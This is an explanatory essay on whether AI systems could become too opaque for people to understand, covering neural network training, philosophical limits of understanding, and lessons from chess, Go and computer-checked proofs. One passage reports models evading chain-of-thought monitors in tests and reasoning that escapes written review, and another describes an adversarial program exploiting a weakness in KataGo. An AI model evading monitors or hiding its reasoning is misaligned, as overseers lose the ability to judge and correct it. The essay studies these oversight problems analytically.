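# Could AI become too opaque for people to understand, and what would that mean for work and oversight?

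## What does it mean for an AI system to be too opaque to understand?

An AI system is opaque when the people who use or supervise it cannot follow some part of it that matters to them, such as how it computes an answer or why it took a particular action. Today's large AI systems are already partly opaque. Some researchers worry that AI systems will become more opaque as they improve, until they produce proofs, programs and decisions that people cannot follow even with good tools and plenty of time. That would affect human work, because somebody would still have to accept or reject what the systems produce. It would also affect oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it.

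### A program that nobody wrote

Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers leave a tip because a person programmed that feature. He says that models like Claude come about differently.

Engineers start with a neural network, which is a very large arithmetic formula laid out in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets how much that connection counts), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome on. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. The training software then feeds in an example, say a sentence with its last word missing, and measures the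 error L between the network's guess and the right word. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight w would reduce that error, and the software moves every weight a little that way:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error as w alone changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training then moves to the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a large model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then run further rounds of training that reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

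*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the transparent training procedure from the opaque trained network, noting that students in a first machine learning course often write the training code themselves.

Even the trained network is transparent in one sense, since its owners can print out every weight. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that such a network is "fully transparent" as mathematics. But nobody can, in general, translate the formula into terms that show a person how the parts contribute to the output. No engineer picked the weights for a reason, so there is no design to consult. Amodei, quoting his colleague Chris Olah, says these systems are "grown more than they are built". The network also spreads what it has learned across many neurons, and most single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. According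 to Amodei, this mixing, which researchers call superposition, occurs because it lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. The effect of changing one weight also depends on the values of the others, so reading the weights one at a time doesn't explain what the network does.

### Four things that can be opaque

People who call an AI system a black box may have quite different parts of it in mind.

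One part of an AI system that can be opaque is its internal computation, the arithmetic that runs between the question and the answer. For example, in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside a Claude model to see how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths running side by side, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. The model could instead have memorised a table of sums or learned the method that children are taught at school.

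A model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from what happened inside it. Many models write out a chain of thought, working through the problem before they answer, and most will explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. When the researchers asked how the model had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but it was not what the model had done. Developers care about this because they read chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, which records "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that a reader can judge less of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI adds that the evidence of models evading its monitors comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade them.

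A system's output can be opaque too, whether it is a proof, a program or a plan. The 1976 proof that four colours suffice for any flat map relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, far too many to work through by hand. People had written the program and knew what it did, but no reader could take in the whole proof. Conversely, a neural network that nobody can decipher might produce a half-page proof that any mathematician could follow.

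People may also not know a system's full range of abilities, meaning everything it could do if somebody asked in the right way. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, although they had not shown that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, they could not rule it out. Tests only sample what a model does, and the sample can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

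Progress on one of these doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. A programmer can check code line by line without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, and a full explanation of how a model adds two numbers gives almost no information about what else it can do.

### Too much to read, too hard to grasp, or secret

The most familiar cause of opacity is the volume of computation. The Anthropic researchers needed a few hours to understand what their tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. Modern chains of thought run to thousands of words. If effort grew only in proportion to length, and 50 words took three hours, a 5,000-word chain would take 300 hours, or nearly two months of one person's work, to explain a single answer. Amodei reports that his company had identified over 30 million features (patterns of activity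 that match a recognisable concept) in one mid-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. More people and better tools can reduce the problem of volume, however.

Ideas that are hard to grasp pose a different problem from having too much to read. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. All you would get, he wrote, is "a mountain of computer tape", which is too much for anyone to read. Weinberg also asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Reading faster would not help with that, because a reader needs the concept of temperature first.

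Understanding a neural network may require concepts that nobody has yet. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and they propose coining new words to help the two communicate. They created one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. People already understood length and variety, so the demonstration is better evidence that new words can steer models than that people can learn a machine's concepts. A further question is whether some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding, a possibility that philosophers call cognitive closure.

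The remaining cause of opacity is secrecy, the only one that people could end by deciding to. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. They also run internal models more capable than anything the public can use. Some of their reasons for secrecy are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. Disclosure would help outsiders a good deal, but it would not make the weights easier to interpret, since the developers already have them and cannot interpret them either.

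Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the best-known classification of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Her three forms are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code), and a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over very many variables and the way people reason. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) cites Burrell in applying the point to language models, saying that we cannot simply "look inside" to see how they work. Burrell's mismatch covers both the volume of material to examine and the difficulty of understanding it. Extra staff would help with volume but might do nothing for difficulty. Technical illiteracy is a limitation of the audience, which a programming course can fix.

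### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, put the audience into the definition itself. He was writing about scientific simulations, but philosophers of AI have taken over his terms. His definitions concern a process, a knower X and a time t. Some elements of the process are "epistemically relevant", which roughly means that they bear on whether its result deserves belief. Then:

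- The process is *epistemically opaque* to X at t just in case there is at least one relevant element that X does not know at t.
- The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

The first definition is easy to satisfy, since one missing element is enough. It also leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

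The second definition depends on the word "impossible", which could suggest a permanent barrier. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) instead attributes the impossibility to the knower's limited time, money and computing power. Humphreys' own text mostly supports this reading. He writes of what no person or group can do "in practice", and he thinks one kind of opacity in simulations would disappear, without any change in human nature, if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can handle now. So a process that is "essentially" opaque in his sense may still become clear one day. Humphreys later coined a separate term for neural networks, "representational opacity". According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the problem is partly that nobody can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions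 about.

The answer also depends on who X is. An algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out. The delivery app is opaque to its customers but clear to the engineers who built it, whereas a language model is opaque to its customers and mostly opaque to its engineers too. The strictest test is whether a system would stay opaque to a team of the best experts with AI tools and years to study it. Claude's method of addition was opaque to everyone until a few specialists examined it with new tools. It then became partly clear to them, although the model itself had not changed. It is uncertain how much such tools will eventually explain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as unclear whether this kind of interpretability research (explaining a model's behaviour from the computations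 inside it) offers much unique practical value.

### Knowing that something works and knowing why

People can sometimes use a system well without being able to follow how it works. Understanding a result means being able to say why it holds and what would change under different conditions. Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct or acceptable, however it was reached. Predicting requires even less, only that people get the next case right.

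For some seventy years, doctors could verify that aspirin relieved pain and predict that it would help the next patient, but they could not explain why. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its mechanism only in 1971, when he showed that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so his finding explained why aspirin irritates the stomach, a side effect that had seemed unrelated.

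Amodei notes that AI models have already become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but the patterns behind their predictions are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight.

Some AI experts in a report by Fortune (2025) dismiss the black box problem altogether, arguing that human minds are often inscrutable too and we depend on other people every day. This is a fair argument that trust doesn't require seeing the inner workings, but we trust aspirin and accountants because they have a long record under familiar conditions. AI systems have a short record, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their performance on tests before release does not reliably predict their behaviour in real use. Computer scientists also cannot yet give the quantitative reliability guarantees that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet.

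### A weak claim and a strong claim

People often conflate two claims about AI opacity. The weak claim is that the people who supervise AI systems will become unable to understand them in the time available. The strong claim is that no human could ever understand such systems, whatever tools they had and however long they tried.

Evidence bears differently on the weak and strong claims. The weak claim concerns particular people with a deadline, so observation can settle it case by case. The hours experts spent on one short prompt support it. The same work counts, if anything, against the strong claim, because the researchers did reach a partial explanation. One real success would refute the strong claim for the system in question, but no number of failures could prove it, since someone might succeed later. Its defenders therefore need an argument about the limits of human minds.

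Many public claims fall between the two. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning steps became "completely opaque to humans". If a model reasoned without writing anything down, reviewers who rely on reading could not follow its reasoning. Researchers with the right tools might still recover some of it, so even this case falls short of the strong claim.

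Even the weak claim would make supervision harder, because explanations could come too late. Humphreys remarks that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive. Similarly, an explanation that comes a month after a payment has gone through cannot stop the payment. If only the weak claim is true, slower deployment, more reviewers and better tools could all help. If the strong claim is true, they would not bring understanding any closer, and people would have to choose between relying on results they can at best check and doing without them.

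## Are there limits in principle to what people can understand?

The strong claim that no human could ever understand certain AI systems draws on a philosophical debate about the limits of human minds. That debate is much older than the worry about neural networks, and its main example has often been consciousness.

### Minds without the right concepts

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A rat may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist. In McGinn's view, a property that people cannot grasp may likewise be real and natural, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily.

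He argues that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it gives rise to consciousness, since the alternative is a miracle.
2. People could find that property only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience doesn't reveal it. A person in pain feels the pain, but not how the pain depends on her neurons.
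4. Observing the brain doesn't reveal it either. The senses show things laid out in space, and nothing of that sort seems able to explain an experience.
5. Theorising beyond what the senses show doesn't help, because people build theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. They got the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale.

McGinn adds that if our descendants still formed concepts the way we do, bigger brains would not help them. The strong claim depends on a limit like this, which comes from the kind of mind people have rather than its speed.

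The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, which McGinn supports partly by asking readers to imagine a brain property that would remove the mystery, expecting that they can't. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, points out that McGinn regards closure as an intuition, and objects that it fits the history of ideas badly. The argument also doesn't easily apply to AI. McGinn's difficulty is explaining experience in terms of physical facts, whereas a network's weights, intermediate arithmetic and answers are all numbers or text that people can inspect.

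McGinn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with the distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014) argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that mysteries obviously exist if one accepts modern biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to be limited in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Similarly, an intelligence built differently from ours might wonder why people can't solve problems it finds simple.

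Evolved minds probably have some limits. But Chomsky's argument doesn't show where those limits are, and it gives no particular reason to think AI systems are beyond them.

Chomsky's own history of physics also suggests that people can make progress on a subject even if part of it remains a mystery. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. Later physicists stopped trying to make gravity conceivable and settled for a theory they could understand. Chomsky sees this as lowering the goals of science. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, is more hopeful about such cases, since people may be able to understand a theory that baffles their intuitions. People can explain tides and orbits with their theory of gravity, and understanding an AI system that well would help anyone supervising it.

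### Exact explanations that nobody can use

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that there are two limits on how well people can understand AI. The first, which he calls unexplainability, is that for some decisions an intelligent system makes, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

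He gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the weights would be accurate but would just be a copy of the model. Naming only the two most important facts would make the explanation easy to follow, but it would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision.

A short explanation works when the facts it leaves out have too little combined effect to change the decision. Suppose each fact adds or subtracts points, and the bank lends if the total is above zero. If the two biggest facts add 5 and 4 points and the other 98 subtract 0.1 each, the total is 9 − 9.8 = −0.8, so the bank refuses the loan even though both main facts favoured approval. If the other 98 subtracted only 0.01 each, the total would be 8.02, and the two main facts would explain the approval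 quite well. In a real network the facts also interact, which makes the combined effect of the omitted facts harder to work out.

Yampolskiy supports his general claim with a counting argument about compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Any lossless method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more. If an explanation has to be a shorter version of the model with nothing relevant missing, some possible models have no explanation.

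This is correct, but the strings that resist compression are those without patterns, and people don't choose AI models at random. Most sequences of letters are gibberish that won't compress, yet English text compresses well. Training on text and images, which are full of patterns, may leave patterns in the network that a good explanation could use. Counting all possible models doesn't show how many patterns the real ones contain. Yampolskiy considers limiting AI systems to decisions they can explain, but he objects that this would mean giving up better decisions, a loss some users might accept.

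Yampolskiy also pairs AI decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given set of axioms, so he infers that some decisions have no explanation. He grants that the pairing need not preserve what the decisions are about, which is a large concession. A network that refuses a mortgage computes its answer in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the network gives that output. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of explanation, though the explanation may be useless and doesn't show that the refusal was wise.

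Near the end, Yampolskiy writes that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could understand them in theory with infinite time. Although he talks of impossibility, this supports the weak claim, which is about what people can follow in the time they have.

### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, describes an obstacle to prediction he calls computational irreducibility. Astronomers can use a formula to calculate an idealised planet's position in any future year without working through the years in between. Wolfram thinks many systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to go through almost as many steps as they do.

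His examples include cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

- If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black.
- If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white.
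- In every other case it turns white.

Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, but the pattern it produces looks random, and Wolfram thinks it is probably irreducible. A person can therefore know exactly how a system works at each step and still be unable to predict what it will do later.

Even a superhuman AI would have to run an irreducible process to find out what it does, and a person with a laptop can run rule 30 too. So irreducibility gives no reason to think that machines will understand things that people can't. But it does mean that someone supervising an AI system might have to run it to learn what it will do, preferably using a copy in a setting where it can't do harm.

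### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that there are truths people can never understand. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the central passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory.

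Deutsch starts from the premise that a brain is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run. Other minds' hardware could then be better only in speed or memory, and people can add to both, as they have long done with pencil and paper. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he extends this to specialised brain parts, arguing that if an alien had one that gave it mathematical insight, a device that computed the same signals could do the same job for a person. He thinks that saying something would still be beyond us after all these additions is the same as saying that the world is inexplicable, or "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained.

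History gives him some support. Writing lets people follow an argument too long to hold in memory, mathematical notation lets them state many cases in one line, and computers do the arithmetic. People also divide the work. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part has people who understand it, and they can question one another. This works best when the thing can be divided into parts that people can study separately, which is difficult with a neural network.

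These aids weaken the comparison with animals, since a rat in a maze has no language, no notes and no colleagues. Chomsky himself mentions that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. But *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) calls human language itself "horribly limited" and asks whether mathematics, which people formulate in language, is deeply limited too. The success of science may also lead us to overestimate how much we can understand. Wolfram suspects that theoretical science has done so well partly because it has kept to subjects simple enough to have shortcuts.

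Chomsky's direct answer to Deutsch is that something can be infinite and still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. This is a fair warning about arguments from endless progress, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from universal computers, because a universal computer can run programs written for other machines (and an English speaker can learn Greek). Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't fit McGinn well either, because McGinn insists that the theory people cannot grasp is as ordinary as the theory of how the liver makes bile.

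The main disagreement is about whether running a program amounts to understanding it. One participant in the online discussion imagines working out a gigantic number by hand, with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, and having no idea what the result meant. Another says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but without any idea why he was doing it. Deutsch could reply that such a person lacks background theories and can learn them. That is plausible for a child, who can later learn mathematics, but nobody has shown that it holds for every possible theory. If the person needs so many added computers that most of the thinking happens in them, it is also unclear in what sense the person understands the result.

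Even if Deutsch is right, universality rules out only the strong claim. He tells Patel that many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. Knowing that she could understand a model with unlimited time and memory does little to help a safety reviewer who has a week to approve it.

### A trillion numbers and a cubic metre of air

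A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in it, and a person reading a trillion of them at one per second, without stopping, would need about 31,700 years. Nobody could understand a model of this size by reading it through, but people do understand many things that are too large to read through.

A cubic metre of air contains more than 10^25 molecules, over ten trillion times as many as the model has parameters. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet an engineer can predict that halving the volume of the air at a constant temperature will double its pressure. Deutsch similarly points out in *The Fabric of Reality* that nobody could memorise all the observations of the planets, but astronomers understand how planets move because they have the right theory.

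A gas can be summarized briefly because its pressure is an average over an enormous number of similar molecules. If N molecules contribute independently, the random variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which for 10^25 molecules is about one part in three trillion. Swapping two oxygen molecules would leave the pressure unchanged. A model's parameters are different because training has adjusted each one to work with the others. Shuffling them would wreck the model, even though their average would stay the same.

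The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld set out an exact condition for an accurate summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, group the cells of an automaton into blocks and replace each block with a single summary cell. Write a for the starting row, f for one step of the full rule, P for the summary and g for a rule that updates the summary directly. The summary is accurate over T steps if, for every starting row,

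P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a))

Running the full system and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then running the simpler rule. This requires that the details left out of the summary never affect the details kept in it.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges at a steady rate. They found a summary for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. They found none for the other 16, including rule 30, and don't know whether more computing power would have helped.

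A summary can also be accurate and nearly worthless. Rule 110 is irreducible, yet the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found a perfectly predictable summary of it. The summary tracks a pattern of five cells that the rule never produces, so it is blank forever after the first step. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every automaton has a simple description at a large enough scale. Such descriptions help people who have large-scale questions, but a bank that wants to know whether an AI agent will send one payment to the wrong account needs a summary that keeps that detail.

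Some systems have no explanation that is both short and complete. If a model has memorised a million randomly assigned phone numbers, a full account of its behaviour has to contain all of them. Large language models store a great many facts, so a full account of one would probably be very long even if its methods turned out to be simple. Explaining a single answer can be much easier. For any one phone number, it is enough to say that the model looked up the name and returned the stored number. Supervisors could often manage with explanations like this, provided they could show, as in the mortgage example, that nothing left out would have changed the answer.

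## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics when machines moved ahead?

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs of open mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read them. Some of the most direct evidence on whether humans get left behind permanently comes from what people have learned from these machines.

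### Human ideas inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network scores positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure explores how the game could continue. Because it never saw a human game, it could have developed ideas with no counterpart in human chess, which would have made its play nearly impossible to explain.

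McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether this had happened. They took a broad range of concepts that ordinary chess programs already calculate, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For many positions they recorded z, the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces, and fitted a simple formula called a linear probe:

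c ≈ w·z + b

Here c is the value of the concept in that position, w is a list of mostly zero weights, and b is a constant. If the formula gives roughly the right value in new positions, that layer carries information about the concept.

The probes recovered many human concepts, often more accurately than the same method could from a plain description of the board, so the network had computed something like them on its own. Early in training, its scores for positions depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later.

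McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network may contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. The probes also recovered the concepts incompletely, which left open whether AlphaZero had ideas that people lacked.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people. Their method had five steps:

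1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the continuation its search rated best with inferior ones it had also examined.
2. They looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers, that told the two apart. At every move t it had to satisfy v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t), where z⁺ comes from the best continuation and z⁻ from an inferior one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Among the vectors that passed, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out irrelevant information.
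3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrated the concept, then tried new ones. They kept concepts that helped it match the full program's moves.
4. They tested whether each concept was new to people, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games could.
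5. They gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved one set, studied AlphaZero's continuations for it, and then solved a fresh set.

The grandmasters received no verbal explanations or names for the concepts. Their scores count a puzzle as solved when the answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
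|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. The trade leaves White better if the pawn has moved, but losing if it hasn't. Someone who grasps this understands the plan rather than just copying a move, because they know why it works and when it would fail.

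The evidence is thin, however. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. Treating the 13 concepts as separate measurements gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say the lesson may partly have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which would have helped to test that possibility.

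How the concepts were selected also matters. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Some of the discarded vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Others might be ideas that people could never learn, but we can't tell from the experiment how many. The experiment shows that the best human players could learn some of what AlphaZero had found, so it is evidence against the strong claim only for those concepts.

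### Perfect play without reasons

Endgame tables, also from chess, are a much less encouraging example. They list every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. A program builds a table by working backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position where a player can give checkmate in one move, then every position where every legal move leads to one of those, and so on until nothing is left to mark.

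Anyone can understand this procedure, and it involves no neural network. Yet the longest win in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves, and experts cannot explain what most of those moves accomplish. Tim Krabbé, a chess writer who studied similar endings, thought a grandmaster would play them no better than a beginner.

People have learned a little from the tables. In the 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended by looking up its moves in a table. Textbooks described this ending as a routine win, but Browne could not beat the computer's unfamiliar defence within the 50 moves allowed. He studied the ending for some weeks and then won a second attempt with no moves to spare.

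AlphaZero's network must evaluate a vast number of positions with a limited number of weights, so its training favours patterns that apply to many of them. A chess endgame table stores the answer for each position separately and needs no patterns. Some of the long wins it contains may have no explanation much shorter than the list of moves. Whether people can learn from a machine therefore depends partly on its strength and partly on whether it contains general ideas.

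### Go players got better, and so did their opponents

AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol was move 37 of their second game. The program estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it. A year later, a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely from self-play, beat the version that played Ke Jie by 89 games to 11.

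Go players nevertheless improved once they could study with such programs. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

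A natural experiment makes it less likely that players would have improved over those years anyway. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes how Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The review also reports that move quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off, with younger players gaining the most.

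It is harder to tell how much of this improvement is understanding. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, when a program of this kind became publicly available. Players can memorise an opening without knowing why it works, and even a move that no professional had played before may have come from a program.

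The gap also remains very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. A player rated D points below an opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of their games, so a human rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600.

It was therefore surprising when amateurs began to beat a superhuman program. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. Their program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo responded too late. The attacking program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program in ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick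 and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Go professionals had studied with programs like KataGo for years without noticing a weakness that it shared with other leading programs. A supervisor judging KataGo by its record would have found almost nothing to correct. But once an attacking program had exposed the weakness, ordinary players could recognise and exploit it. People can sometimes find faults in a system that is far better than they are, though in this case they needed another machine's help.

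### Proofs too long to read

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. This map, they showed, would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. Their computer program then showed that any map containing one of these arrangements could be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map could. Every map smaller than the supposed one can be, because it was the smallest that needed five, so the supposed map cannot exist.

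The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians expect to be able to read a proof from start to finish and be convinced by it. Here they had to trust a computer for the crucial step, which made their knowledge of the theorem partly experimental, like knowledge in physics. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, whose results had always proved correct. Eventually Simon's arguments became too long for anyone to check, and Martians accepted "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was the same kind of justification, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

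Mathematicians had always relied on other people's theorems without checking them all, so computers may have changed mathematics less than Tymoczko thought. But somebody had usually read each part of a theorem's proof when people wrote it. An AI system's proof that nobody has read is closer to Tymoczko's imagined case of a Martian whose results other mathematicians accept on his authority.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof combined some 300 pages of text with very large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales then led a project to check the whole proof by computer, which took until 2014. Georges Gonthier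 had completed a similar check of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

### What a proof assistant checks

Hales and Gonthier turned their arguments into formal proofs. An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, which is written in a precise artificial language, every step must follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. For example, one rule lets the writer add "B" to a proof that already contains "A" and "if A then B".

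A proof assistant such as Lean is software for writing and checking these proofs. People or AI systems can propose the steps by any method, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks each one. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, the computer and the axioms, but not whoever found the proof. This largely answers the objection about Simon, because a simple program can check a proof even if nobody understands the machine that produced it.

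Lean's kernel confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may differ from what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and the statement is therefore automatically true. In real work, a long list of technical conditions could hide the same problem. Standard definitions can also surprise people. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 equals 0, so a carelessly written formula can mean something different from the same formula on paper.

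Formalisation still makes verification much easier, because an expert can check a statement and its definitions far more quickly than a thousand-page argument. But it doesn't by itself help people understand the proof. A Lean proof may contain thousands of tiny correct steps and give a reader no idea why the theorem holds or how to adapt the argument to another problem.

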